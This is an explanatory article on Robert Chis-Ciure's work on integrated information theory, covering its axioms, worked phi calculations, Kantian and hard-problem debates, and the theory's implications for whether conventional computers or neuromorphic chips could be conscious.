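# Robert Chis-Ciure on integrated information theory and artificial consciousness

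## Who Robert Chis-Ciure is and what integrated information theory says

Robert Chis-Ciure is a philosopher and consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex. Much of his published work concerns integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, first proposed it in 2004, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. According to IIT, an experience is identical to a certain kind of causal structure, which a physical system specifies through the effects its parts have on one another. The theory doesn't define experience in terms of intelligence or behaviour, so it has unusual implications for machines.

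Chis-Ciure has defended the philosophical starting points of integrated information theory. He and Francesco Ellia have set out what the theory implies for artificial consciousness, meaning experience in a non-living system made by people. He has also developed a method for stating what an experiment on a theory of consciousness can show. He has published little directly on current AI systems.

### Career and works

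Chis-Ciure studied philosophy at the University of Bucharest, taking a bachelor's degree in 2016 and a master's in 2018 before starting a doctorate there. From January to October 2021 he held a Fulbright scholarship in Tononi's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to his profile on the laboratory's website, he planned to examine in his thesis whether IIT's claim about what an experience is has the same standing as Kant's a priori principles. Kant held that these principles come before all experience, because without them nothing could be an object of knowledge. Chis-Ciure expected to defend the thesis early in 2022, and by the end of June that year he was depositing papers under the title of doctor.

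Fellowships followed with Georg Northoff, a neuroscientist and philosopher in Ottawa, and with the philosopher David Chalmers at New York University, according to the Wolfram Institute's profile *Robert Chis-Ciure*. He now works in the laboratory of the neuroscientist Anil Seth, and the University of Sussex lists him as a research fellow in informatics. His main works are these:

- 2021, with Francesco Ellia: *Facing up to the Hard Problem as an Integrated Information Theorist*, on Chalmers's question of why physical processes come with experience at all.
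- 2022, alone: Chis-Ciure's *The Transcendental Deduction of Integrated Information Theory*, a Kantian reading of the theory's foundations.
- 2022, with Ellia: Ellia and Chis-Ciure's *Consciousness and Complexity*, a comparison of IIT with a biological theory of consciousness.
- 2024, with Lucia Melloni and Georg Northoff: Chis-Ciure, Melloni and Northoff's *A measure centrality index for systematic empirical comparison of consciousness theories*.
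- 2025, with the biologist Michael Levin: *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, which PhilSci Archive holds as a preprint.
- 2026, alone: Chis-Ciure's *No Support Beyond Reach*, which extends the 2024 index from failed predictions to successful ones.

His theoretical tools changed between Wisconsin and Sussex. Neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle describes living things as systems that persist by minimizing the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. It is associated with two kinds of model, predictive coding and active inference. In predictive coding, the brain predicts its own input and passes on the errors. In active inference, an animal can also reduce an error by acting until its prediction comes true.

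In his Wisconsin statement, Chis-Ciure granted that this framework contains some Kantian ideas, but he thought it "fails to capture what is essential for consciousness: its intrinsicality". Intrinsicality means that an experience exists for the one who has it. He blamed the failure on a notion of information that he called purely extrinsic. At Sussex, he and his colleagues now model properties of experience with hybrids of predictive coding and active inference, and test the models by experiment. They also apply machine learning to large datasets to chart people's inner lives, using AI as a tool rather than studying it.

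There is no good evidence that this marks a break with IIT. He qualified the old verdict with the words "at the moment", and his later profile doesn't mention a break. Someone could use Friston's mathematics to model how an experience varies and still think Tononi is right about what experience is. Working in Seth's laboratory doesn't commit him to Seth's views either.

### From axioms to postulates

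Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, start from the fact that experience exists and look for properties that every conceivable experience must have. They find five, which they call axioms. In most scientific theories of consciousness, the starting point is instead the brain, and the aim is to find the process in it that gives rise to experience.

To test whether a property of experience is an axiom, one tries to conceive of an experience without it. Unity passes this test. A person looking at a bedroom sees its left and right sides together, and if one person saw only the left side and another only the right, there would be two experiences, each of them unified. A sense of self, space and the flow of time fail the test, because people can conceive of experiences that lack them. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Integrated information theory (IIT)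 4.0* that some people even have such experiences, in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

Nobody can tell from the axioms alone which lumps of matter are conscious, so the next step is to restate each axiom as a postulate, a requirement on the substrate. The substrate is the set of physical units, such as neurons or logic gates, whose causal interactions are under study. "Physical" here means only that a thing can "take and make a difference", which requires that something can change its state and that its state can change something else. In principle, an investigator would establish this by putting the units into every possible state and recording how probable each next state is. The table of these probabilities is the only input to the mathematics.

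| Property | Axiom: every experience is | Postulate: the substrate's cause-effect power must |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | for itself, had from within | act within the substrate itself |
| Information | specific, this one and no other | select one particular cause state and effect state |
| Integration | a whole, irreducible to separate experiences | belong to the units as a whole, irreducible to separate subsets |
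| Exclusion | definite, with a border | belong to a definite set of units, neither less nor more |
| Composition | structured, with parts and relations among them | have a matching structure across subsets of units |

Tononi's group regards the axioms as beyond doubt but makes no such claim for the postulates, which Albantakis and colleagues call an "inference to a good explanation". That inference assumes that a world exists independently of anyone's experience, and that we should ideally explain it from its smallest units upward. A reader can therefore accept all five axioms and still reject a postulate. In his Kantian work, Chis-Ciure largely tries to close this gap between the axioms and the postulates.

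A set of units that meets the first four postulates is a complex. To apply the fifth, the investigator goes through every subset of the complex and finds the causes and effects that each subset specifies within the whole. Each link between a cause, a subset and an effect is a distinction, and distinctions that overlap form relations. Together, the distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure. The theory's central claim is that an experience is identical with this structure, not with the neurons or with any function they carry out. If the sky looks extended, something in the arrangement of distinctions and relations has to explain why, "with no additional ingredients".

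The vocabulary changed between IIT 3.0, which Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi published in 2014, and IIT 4.0, from 2023. "Distinctions" replaced "concepts", and "cause-effect structure" or "Φ-structure" replaced "conceptual structure". The "elements" of Tononi's *Integrated information theory* (2015) are now "units". Chis-Ciure still used "central identity" in 2021, while Albantakis and colleagues prefer "explanatory identity". Existence used to be the first of the five axioms but is now a "zeroth" one, and intrinsicality is a separate axiom.

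Besides renaming terms, IIT 4.0 measures relations explicitly, which IIT 3.0 did not, and uses a new measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It also uses separate measures for the roles that Φ alone had in IIT 3.0.

### Φ as a test and as a measure

Integrated information, Φ, is roughly a measure of how far a system's causal power over itself exceeds that of its parts. IIT 3.0 used a single quantity both to identify the conscious system and to measure how conscious it was, while IIT 4.0 uses two.

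The first, φ_s or "small phi", determines what counts as one system. The investigator cuts the system into parts and checks how much less well it then specifies its own past and future. The score comes from the cut that does the least damage for its size. If some cut does no damage, the units are not one system. When candidate systems share units, the one with the highest score is the complex, and under the theory the others do not exist as conscious entities. Albantakis and colleagues give a case with three units in which one pair scores 0.17, the whole trio 0.13, and one member of the pair alone 0.04, so the pair is the complex and the third unit falls outside it.

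The second quantity, Φ or "big phi", is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations in the complex. It measures the amount of consciousness.

A high φ_s therefore doesn't indicate a rich experience. φ_s determines the borders of complexes. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) analysed an eight-unit network in *System Integrated Information*. A lone unit with a strong connection to itself scored 0.49, and a cluster of five units scored 0.12. Both are complexes, since they share no units.

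### Two units that copy each other

The test can be illustrated with two units, A and B, each either ON or OFF. At every step, each unit takes the other's previous state. Both are ON now, so both will be ON at the next step with probability 1. That outcome has a probability of only 1/4 when averaged over the four possible starting states.

To cut a connection is to replace its signal with a coin toss. The formula for the loss on the effect side is

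φ_e = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

where p is the probability of the specified next state in the intact system and p_cut is its probability after the cut. The units are "ibits", or intrinsic bits. Suppose the investigator cuts the connection from A to B. Unit A will still be ON for certain, but B is now a coin toss, so the probability that both are ON falls from 1 to 1/2. The loss is 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1 ibit. With both connections cut, the probability falls to 1/4 and the loss is 2 ibits.

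Larger cuts do more damage, so IIT 4.0 divides each loss by the number of possible connections the cut severs and looks for the lowest result. Here every cut loses 1 ibit per possible connection. IIT 4.0 breaks the tie by taking the cut with the largest undivided loss, which gives 2 ibits for the effect side. The same comparison on the system's past gives 2 ibits for the cause side. The system's score, φ_s, is the smaller of the two values, so φ_s = 2 ibits.

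If A instead keeps its own state from step to step while B still copies A, influence runs only from A to B.

| System | Connection cut | Probability before | Probability after | Effect-side loss (ibits) | Loss per possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying pair | A to B | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying pair | B to A | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying pair | both | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| One-way chain | A to B | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
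| One-way chain | B to A (absent) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-way chain | both | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the fifth row, the cut from B to A severs nothing, so the probability stays at 1 and log₂(1 / 1) is 0. This cut is the weakest link, so φ_s = 0.

Marshall and colleagues count a cut through a connection that isn't there because cutting each direction separately shows when influence runs only one way. If investigators could only cut both directions at once, the chain would show a loss and pass as a single system, even though B contributes nothing to the state of A. In a network of any size, φ_s is zero unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries.

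The chain does contain a complex, which consists of unit A alone. Unit A holds its own state and scores 1 ibit under the 2023 formula. In the copying pair, neither unit has any power over itself by itself, because its next state depends entirely on the other unit.

### The same pair under other measures

Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, applied the 2023 cause-side measure to a set of two-unit systems, averaging over all their states, and again got 2 for mutual copying and 0 for the chain. He thinks the first figure is wrong because each unit in the copying pair only relays its single input, so no information is ever combined. He imagines a brain whose two identical hemispheres only copy their states back and forth, and he doubts that it would have one experience.

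A defender of IIT can dismiss that intuition, because the theory's test is whether the parts depend on each other, and these plainly do. Another of Griffith's results is harder to dismiss. When one unit computes AND and the other computes OR, both units combine two inputs, yet the system averages zero on the 2023 cause-side measure.

Tononi's own group has since changed the score of the copying pair, for a different reason. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue that a perfectly deterministic system makes no difference from its own point of view, because only one next state is possible. They therefore add a second requirement, intrinsic differentiation, equal to −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the specified state. They rename the 2023 paper's intrinsic information "intrinsic specification", and φ_s can't exceed the smaller of specification and differentiation.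 For the exact copying pair p is 1, so differentiation is zero and φ_s falls from 2 to 0.

Adding a little noise restores the integrated information. If each unit copies correctly nine times in ten, p is 0.81, and the 2023 formula gives about 1.37 ibits, while the 2025 formula gives about 0.30.

In two years, the same two units went from the highest score possible for a pair to the lowest, while the five axioms stayed the same. The axioms evidently leave much of the mathematics open, so a claim that IIT counts a system as conscious is incomplete without the version of the formula behind it. Chis-Ciure's 2026 chapter applies a similar rule to experiments: a result bears on a dated version of a theory, such as IIT 4.0 as opposed to 3.0, and a revised theory keeps earlier support only for the parts that did not change.

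## His defence of the theory's philosophical foundations

Changes to the formula for φ_s do not affect the philosophical core of IIT, which consists of the axioms, the step from the axioms to the postulates, and the central identity between an experience and a cause-effect structure. Chis-Ciure has defended all three, first with Ellia against the hard problem of consciousness and then alone with arguments adapted from Kant.

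### Zombies and the hard problem

Neuroscientists can explain how a brain tells colours apart by finding the mechanism that does it. Chalmers's hard problem is that after every such explanation, one can still ask why any of it feels like something. He illustrated this with the zombie, which Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* describes as a mechanism with a human's behaviour and information processing but no conscious experience.

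Chalmers turned the zombie into an argument against physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle all the other facts:

1. One can conceive, without contradiction, of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious.
2. Whatever one can conceive of in this way is possible.
3. If such a world is possible, the physical facts don't settle whether anyone is conscious.
4. So physicalism is false.

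Philosophers mostly dispute the first two premises. Some think the zombie world contains a hidden contradiction. Others grant that people can conceive of it but deny that this makes it possible. Before modern chemistry, people could conceive of water that wasn't H₂O, but water is H₂O and couldn't have been anything else.

In *Facing up to the Hard Problem as an Integrated Information Theorist*, Chis-Ciure and Ellia (2021) argue that the name "hard problem" covers two separate issues, a Core Problem of Consciousness and a Layered Hard Problem that they tie essentially to Chalmers's conceivability argument. If the two are separate, a philosopher could refute premise 2 of that argument and still not know why brain activity comes with experience. A neuroscientist could also work on the Core Problem without holding any view about possible worlds. Chis-Ciure and Ellia claim that IIT withstands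 the conceivability scenarios and can also address the hard problem in its broadest sense.

The theory gives a defender a reply to both disputed premises. Against premise 2, the defender can appeal to the theory's central identity. If an experience is identical with a cause-effect structure, then a being with that structure and no experience is as impossible as water without H₂O, however easy it seems to imagine. A physical duplicate of a conscious person would have the same units with the same causal powers, and so the same experience. This rules out Chalmers's zombie, but not a machine that carries out the same functions on different hardware and has no experience.

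A defender can challenge premise 1 by questioning the word "physically". In IIT 4.0, physical existence is something a conscious observer infers and tests by manipulating things. On this view, there is no self-sufficient physical description of the world from which one could subtract experience. Chis-Ciure (2022), in *The Transcendental Deduction of Integrated Information Theory*, likewise argues that the theory redefines the physical through its own basic concepts. But Tononi's group also assumes a world that exists independently of anyone's experience. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* takes its title from this conflict. If there is such a world, one can again ask whether it could have existed with no experience in it.

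The reply from identity is better, but the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out a well-known weakness in it. Someone who seems to imagine water without H₂O is really imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Supporters of IIT can hardly reject this point, since they hold that an experience exists for the one who has it, so they need another explanation of why zombies seem conceivable. Perhaps nobody can hold the causal structure of billions of neurons in mind, so people imagine a rough outline of a brain and find that the outline doesn't include experience. That kind of intuition doesn't threaten the identity, but any physicalist could give the same explanation, so it doesn't support IIT in particular.

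### Whether starting from experience answers the problem

Tononi (2015) concedes that nobody can infer the existence of consciousness from the physical side, so his theory starts from experience. Barrett, Milinkovic and others (2026), including Chis-Ciure's colleague Anil Seth, describe this in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* as addressing the hard problem "backwards", and consider it creative. Ellia went further in his doctoral thesis, *Integrated Information Theory: An Empirically Testable Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* (2021), where he wrote that the reversal "dissolves the hard problem", a stronger claim than the one in his joint paper with Chis-Ciure.

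"Dissolves" is too strong a word for what IIT does to the hard problem. It's reasonable to take experience as given, since every explanation starts somewhere, but a theory that assumes experience exists can't also explain why it exists, which is the hard problem. IIT instead offers an account of which physical systems have experience and why it feels the way it does. Someone could accept all five axioms, work out the cause-effect structure of a brain, and still ask why that structure should be an experience.

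Garrett Mindt (2017), in *The Problem with the 'Information' in Integrated Information Theory*, argues the same point using another of Chalmers's arguments. Physical descriptions cover only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes. Facts about structure and dynamics entail only more facts of that kind. What an experience is like is not such a fact, so no physical description entails it. Mindt argues that "information" in IIT is a purely structural and dynamical notion, and that IIT therefore doesn't entail what an experience is like either. He thinks the objection also applies to any other theory that explains consciousness through information.

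The mathematics bears him out, since its only input, the table of next-state probabilities, is a description of dynamics.

A supporter of IIT therefore has to deny that what an experience is like goes beyond structure. The best evidence for this is the theory's account of space, which Barrett and colleagues explain with toy networks. In a simple one, four units, A to D, form a row in which neighbours influence each other in both directions. The set AB contributes to the cause-effect structure because it can't be divided without cutting a direct connection. A and C aren't directly connected, so the set AC doesn't contribute. Ten of the fifteen possible sets contribute, namely those that form unbroken stretches of the row. These stretches overlap and contain one another just as the spots along a line in someone's visual field do. On a two-dimensional grid, the same holds for regions of the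 visual field. If the connections run only one way along a chain, the structure gains a direction, which IIT's researchers match with the feeling that time flows.

If looking extended is nothing more than having this pattern of overlaps, Mindt's argument fails for space. Colour is harder, and Barrett and colleagues describe the attempt to link it to particular networks as ongoing. Space also presents a difficulty, because the districts on a city map overlap and contain one another too, yet the map has no experience. Supporters of IIT will answer that a map is only a description, whereas a cause-effect structure is causal power that a system has over itself. That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why having causal power over oneself should feel like anything.

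In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch reads IIT as a form of Russellian monism. According to this view, physics describes only how things relate to one another, and conscious or "protoconscious" properties are the inner nature of those things. Consciousness would then be more than structure, and Mindt's argument would not apply. But Tononi's group wants the cause-effect structure to account for an experience with no additional ingredients, and an inner nature that never appears in the table of probabilities looks very much like an additional ingredient.

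Chis-Ciure and Ellia distinguish the Layered Hard Problem from the Core Problem. Anyone who accepts the theory's central identity can answer the zombie argument, and so the Layered Hard Problem. But the identity does much less to answer the Core Problem, because it is exactly what someone puzzled by that problem wants explained.

### A Kantian route to the postulates

*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) describes a separate difficulty, an "unbridged gap" between the axioms and the postulates. It gives the information axiom as an example. Even if every experience is informative, it isn't clear why the mechanisms in a brain should have to specify selective causes and effects within the system.

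Chis-Ciure's solution comes from Kant, who borrowed the word "deduction" from lawyers. For them, a deduction established a person's right to something, such as land. Kant asked what right people have to apply concepts like cause and substance to everything they encounter, since no amount of observation could show that every event must have a cause. He answered that without these concepts, people would not experience objects or events, only a jumble of sensations. People do experience objects, so they are entitled to the concepts. He listed twelve such concepts, which he called categories. In general, someone making a transcendental argument starts from the fact that we have X, argues that X would be impossible without Y, and concludes that Y holds.

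Chis-Ciure finds nine categories in IIT, which he calls its "categorial lexicon". There are more categories than axioms, so the two lists can't be the same. He argues that the axioms, the postulates and the central identity are all principles that the theory formulates through these nine concepts. The axioms and postulates match because they have a common source. He justifies the categories by a deduction that is partly phenomenological, drawing on how experience presents itself, and partly transcendental in Kant's sense. He also distinguishes conceptual postulates, stated in words, from formalized postulates, stated in mathematics.

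The exclusion axiom shows how much this could achieve:

1. The axiom: an experience is definite, with this content and neither less nor more.
2. The conceptual postulate: the cause-effect power behind it must belong to a definite set of units.
3. The formalized postulate: among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest φ_s is conscious.

A common root could explain the move from 1 to 2, because the same idea of definiteness applies to both experience and its substrate. A critic can object that a definite effect doesn't always need a definite set of causes. For example, a crowd can let out one definite roar when nobody can say exactly who belongs to the crowd. Chis-Ciure can reply that he defines the physical through the categories, but then someone has to show that real brains are physical in his sense.

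The move from 2 to 3 needs another premise. In the earlier three-unit example, the pair was the complex because it outscored the trio, yet the trio is just as definite a set. Definiteness alone doesn't favour the highest score over the lowest. Albantakis and colleagues supply the missing premise with a "principle of maximal existence", by which what exists is what exists the most. This is a substantial metaphysical claim that nobody finds by introspection, so the Kantian argument could at best secure the conceptual postulates. That would still be useful, because it would explain how Tononi's group could change the formula between 2023 and 2025 and keep the same foundations.

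Using Kant's method also means inheriting its problems. In 1967 the philosopher Stephan Körner objected that a transcendental deduction must show that one set of concepts is the only possible one, which nobody can do because nobody can survey all the alternatives. Chis-Ciure offers to clarify this uniqueness problem, but not to solve it. Until it is solved, a rival theorist can propose a different lexicon and derive different postulates.

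Any such argument also depends on a premise of the form "X would be impossible without Y", which raises a further worry. *Transcendental Epistemology* (2024) argues that this premise is necessary but a posteriori, so we can know it only with the help of experience. If that is right, Chis-Ciure's deduction is no more certain than the evidence for its main premise. His position would then be close to that of Albantakis and colleagues, who claim only an inference to a good explanation.

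### Doubts about the axioms themselves

The axioms' common root is of little use if the axioms are wrong. The philosopher Tim Bayne, whose 2018 paper is the subject of The Brains Blog's symposium, holds that an axiom must be self-evidently true of every experience and must constrain what a theory of consciousness can look like. He argues that each of IIT's axioms fails at least one of these tests.

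"Intrinsic existence", for instance, could mean that consciousness is real, but nearly every theorist agrees with that, so the axiom would exclude almost nothing. It could also mean that consciousness depends on nothing outside itself. This reading excludes more, but it isn't self-evident, because many philosophers believe that what a person experiences depends partly on their surroundings and history. On integration, Bayne asks whether hearing a tone while feeling a pain in one's foot is so obviously a single experience. He would rather treat consciousness as a natural kind, starting from a cluster of properties that tend to occur together and looking for the mechanism that keeps them together.

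Mørch replies that the axioms need only be self-evident on introspection. Most of the philosophers Bayne cites reject them for other reasons, such as a wish to fit consciousness into the rest of science. This is a fair answer to the objection that philosophers disagree about the axioms, but it works less well for exclusion, which Barrett and colleagues call "not obvious from introspection", though a reasonable assumption. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, defined an axiom as a self-evident truth and a postulate as an unproven assumption. By those definitions, exclusion should be a postulate. Its status matters because the rule that overlapping systems can't all be conscious is based on it.

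Mørch's second argument is close to Chis-Ciure's. Researchers can check claims about consciousness only in humans and similar animals. To say anything about very different creatures, they need a principle that links consciousness to something observable, but they can't verify that principle in those creatures. So if a general science of consciousness is possible, it must rest on some a priori principle, most plausibly one drawn from how experience presents itself. The argument shows only that researchers need a principle of this kind, not that IIT's is the right one.

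Negro, in *Can the Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness from Consciousness Itself?*, raises a problem that remains even if all the axioms are true. He asks how facts about experience support IIT's particular model, and calls this the "self-evidencing problem". An explanation is self-evidencing when what it explains is also the main evidence for it. For example, a passer-by explains footprints in the snow, and the footprints are the reason to believe that someone passed by. This is harmless when people already know that passers-by leave footprints, but nobody has comparable independent knowledge that cause-effect structures are experiences. The unity of experience therefore supports IIT only if other theories explain unity less well.

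Chis-Ciure's categories would help if they gave a second route to the postulates that didn't rely on the same facts about experience. But part of their justification is phenomenological and so relies on those facts too. Any independent support must therefore come from the transcendental part, which faces the uniqueness problem.

### The identity as a constitutive principle

In a 2025 article in *Philosophical Explorations*, Chis-Ciure treats the central identity as a constitutive a priori principle. Kant thought people know Euclid's geometry a priori, and the idea of such a principle goes back to the crisis his philosophy faced when Einstein described space and time with a different geometry. Colin Klein, the other commentator in the Bayne symposium, uses the same history to warn against trusting axioms just because they seem obvious.

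In 1920, Hans Reichenbach separated two meanings that Kant had combined in the term "a priori": being true for all time, and being constitutive, which means making the objects of a science possible as objects of study. A principle can be constitutive without being true for all time. Michael Friedman later developed the idea with examples from physics. Newton's law of gravitation predicts how planets accelerate, but "acceleration" has a definite meaning only relative to a frame of reference, and the laws of motion pick out a suitable frame. Astronomers can test the law of gravitation by observation only because they already accept the laws of motion.

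Applied to IIT, the thought would be that a claim about the cause-effect structure of someone's brain implies nothing about what that person feels unless something connects the two. The central identity connects them, so researchers who test IIT's predictions about experience must already be using that identity. An ordinary hypothesis, such as a claim about which part of the brain contains the complex, can turn out false without refuting the identity.

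Tononi's group presents the identity differently. *IIT Wiki* (Hendren et al., 2024) has one section on the identity as explanatory and another on it as a good explanation. If the identity is an explanation, a better one could replace it. Suppose doctors found a patient who was vividly conscious although every estimate of integrated information was near zero. Someone who holds the identity as an explanatory hypothesis would count this as evidence against it, whereas someone who holds it as a constitutive principle would first suspect the estimates, the choice of units or the formula.

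That can seem to permit ignoring contrary evidence, so it matters what would justify giving up the principle. For Friedman, scientists replace constitutive principles when a framework has persistent problems and a new one can account for its successes. Two findings by Barrett and colleagues look like problems of this sort, and neither depends on a failed prediction.

One objection is that Φ is not well-defined for real physical systems, and nobody has computed it for any. Its value depends on how one divides the system into units, the length of the time step, and what counts as a unit's state. IIT's rule is to choose whatever divisions give the highest values. But the calculation assumes discrete units, while fundamental physics describes continuous fields, so Barrett and colleagues conclude that the theory needs to be reformulated in terms of fields. If researchers can't say which structure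 is identical to experience, the identity can hardly make research possible. Chis-Ciure could answer that physicists used Newton's calculus for well over a century before mathematicians made it rigorous. That is a decent reply, though those physicists could calculate the orbits of real planets.

The other is that much of the research seems possible without the identity. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong" IIT, which identifies experiences with the theory's quantities everywhere, from "weak" IIT, which looks only for physical measures that help explain consciousness in particular experimental settings. They argue that weak IIT explains the success of a clinical brain measure inspired by IIT as well as strong IIT does. They find it hard to imagine anyone inventing that measure without some version of IIT, but this concerns only how the measure originated. If weak IIT is enough to design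 and interpret such experiments, the science of consciousness does not depend on the identity, even though strong IIT does.

Rival theorists can also use Chis-Ciure's move. Someone who thinks experience is the broadcasting of information across the brain can declare that identity constitutive of their own research. Both sides would have a principle that no single experiment could overturn, and the choice between them would depend on which research programme did better over time. The constitutive reading explains why the central identity is so hard to refute, but gives no reason to think it is true.

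## What the theory implies for conscious machines, and how a biological theory differs

If an experience is identical with a cause-effect structure, the material of the units makes no difference, and a machine could in principle be conscious. Ellia and Chis-Ciure examine this consequence by comparing IIT with neurobiological naturalism, Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt's theory that consciousness emerges only from life and complex nervous systems. Feinberg and Mallatt had already noted a similarity: both theories give feedback between groups of neurons an important role. Ellia and Chis-Ciure asked whether the theories agree on anything deeper.

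### Consciousness as a product of life

Feinberg and Mallatt explain consciousness as built up in three levels. The first consists of features that all living things share, such as a boundary between the organism and its surroundings, cells that interact at several scales, and behaviour directed at survival. The second adds a multicellular body, neurons, reflexes and a simple "core brain" that controls functions like arousal and the body's internal balance. In their view, an animal with only these two levels has no experience.

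The third level adds what Feinberg and Mallatt call special neurobiological features. The brain has at least about 100,000 neurons, of many types, and receives input from elaborate sense organs. Widely separated groups of neurons are densely connected in both directions. Such a brain can form mapped images, in which the layout of active neurons matches the layout of the scene or the body, and it can mark what the animal senses as good or bad.

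Feinberg and Mallatt derived the list by assuming that an animal with demonstrable neural maps experiences images, and that an animal that can learn complex behaviour from rewards and punishments has feelings. They looked for the animals that meet these criteria and then for other features those animals share. They concluded that consciousness arose independently in several groups, including vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, roughly 560 to 520 million years ago.

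The figure of 100,000 neurons is uncertain. Mallatt made his own comparison with IIT in *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (2021), where he concedes that absolute measures of complexity are hard to obtain. He classes a roundworm with 140 neurons in its brain as unconscious and arthropods with 100,000 or fewer as conscious, so the lower limit is somewhere between the two.

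| Question | Integrated information theory | Neurobiological naturalism |
|---|---|---|
| What is consciousness? | A fundamental feature of reality | A physical process that emerges in complex living brains |
| What can realise it? | Any substrate with the right causal structure | Only a nervous system in a living body |
| How would one detect it? | By finding a maximally irreducible cause-effect structure | By checking for life, reflexes and the special features |
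| Where does the theory start? | From properties of experience | From observation of the physical world |

Ellia and Chis-Ciure consider whether these differences rule out even a "minimal unifying model", the philosopher Wanja Wiese's term for a model that lists only necessary properties of consciousness, leaves room for more specific descriptions, and brings out assumptions that existing theories share. They conclude that IIT and neurobiological naturalism share too few core assumptions for such a model. IIT holds that consciousness is fundamental and that causal structure alone matters, which is incompatible with neurobiological naturalism's view that consciousness emerged in the Cambrian and requires life. They think unification is impossible "at the moment", but they don't rule out that one of the theories might change.

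They are right about the metaphysics. But Wiese's standard requires only shared necessary properties, and on both theories, consciousness requires parts of the brain to influence one another in both directions. A minimal model could start with this two-way influence and leave open whether life is also necessary.

### From software to hardware

IIT and the biological theory make opposite predictions about machines. Ellia and Chis-Ciure define artificial consciousness broadly, to include other kinds of hardware as well as the simulated neural networks of contemporary AI. Under IIT, consciousness depends on whether a system has real causal power over itself. Non-living things can have this power, and even a grid of eight nodes could in principle have an experience.

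Software has no such power of its own, just as a simulated black hole doesn't bend space-time, so whether an AI system is conscious depends on its hardware. Most computers have a von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out. Ellia and Chis-Ciure write that current chips of this kind have "a strictly feed-forward modular organization" and therefore fail the integration postulate. A neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate neurons and their connections, would be conscious if it had feedback that satisfied all the postulates. To judge a particular system by IIT, however, someone must first work out its cause-effect structure and whether its Φ is positive.

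Much of this comes from other researchers. Tononi and Koch (2015) made the argument about simulation in *Consciousness*, using a giant star as their example. Ellia and Chis-Ciure credit the point about neuromorphic hardware to a later work by Koch. They report what follows from IIT but don't endorse its view of machines over Feinberg and Mallatt's.

The ocean analogy isn't an argument by itself, because a simulated calculator does add even though a simulated ocean isn't wet. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state consists in the role it plays, think consciousness is more like adding. To reject this view, a supporter of IIT needs the theory's central identity, which already assumes that experience is a matter of causal structure.

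Feinberg flatly denies that a machine could be conscious. In a 2013 paper, he and Mallatt considered the objection that computers also map their inputs, and answered that brains have a unique architecture with two-way communication between levels. That answer alone wouldn't exclude a neuromorphic chip, so ruling one out depends on the requirement that a conscious system be alive.

Mallatt allows an exception to the requirement of life. He told Ellia and Chis-Ciure that a machine could count as conscious if it matched the complexity of biological systems and integrated many kinds of sensory information, so that it could move independently, find its own power, survive and reproduce in nature. He doesn't expect such a machine in the foreseeable future, and both men treat life as the safest requirement for now.

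With this exception, the disagreement with IIT is also about which machines could be conscious, and not only about living and non-living things. A neuromorphic chip that sat on a shelf and met all of IIT's postulates would be conscious under IIT, but it would fail Mallatt's conditions. A self-sustaining robot with a conventional computer for a brain might meet Mallatt's conditions, but IIT would deny that the computer as a whole had any experience.

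### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

IIT researchers, including Tononi and Koch, have since analysed a model of a conventional computer. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of systems in which a basic stored-program computer simulates a smaller system. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues) describes the set-up and proposes further work.

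The first target has four units, P, Q, R and S, and the computer that simulates it has 117. The computer's data registers hold the target's current state, and its program holds the target's table of transitions. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the two to find the next state. Buffer units store the result until a clock allows it into the data registers. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, and it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

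The target is a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with few distinctions and relations and a Φ of 6 or less. For comparison, one three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analysed has a Φ of 21.01 ibits.

These results support Ellia and Chis-Ciure's conclusion about conventional computers but not their reason for it. The computer is modular, but it isn't strictly feed-forward, because the simulated state travels in a loop from the data registers through the multiplexer and the buffers and back. Albantakis and colleagues point out that a purely feed-forward circuit can't support any cause-effect structure, so such a circuit couldn't contain the 24 complexes.

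Marshall and colleagues instead blame bottlenecks, components that all causal influence has to pass through. Tononi and Koch gave a different reason in their 2014 preprint. They suspected that a computer would break down into many small complexes because each component has few inputs and outputs. A one-way connection like the one in the two-unit chain would be enough to bring the whole computer's score to zero. For example, the clock might drive the registers while nothing drives the clock.

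The computer's fragments also complicate the claim that it isn't conscious. Ellia and Chis-Ciure write that a positive Φ is the only requirement for consciousness. By that standard, each of the 24 complexes has a tiny experience, unrelated to whatever the computer is simulating. Albantakis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a computer could match everything people do without experiencing anything, "or at least anything resembling, in quantity and quality," what people experience.

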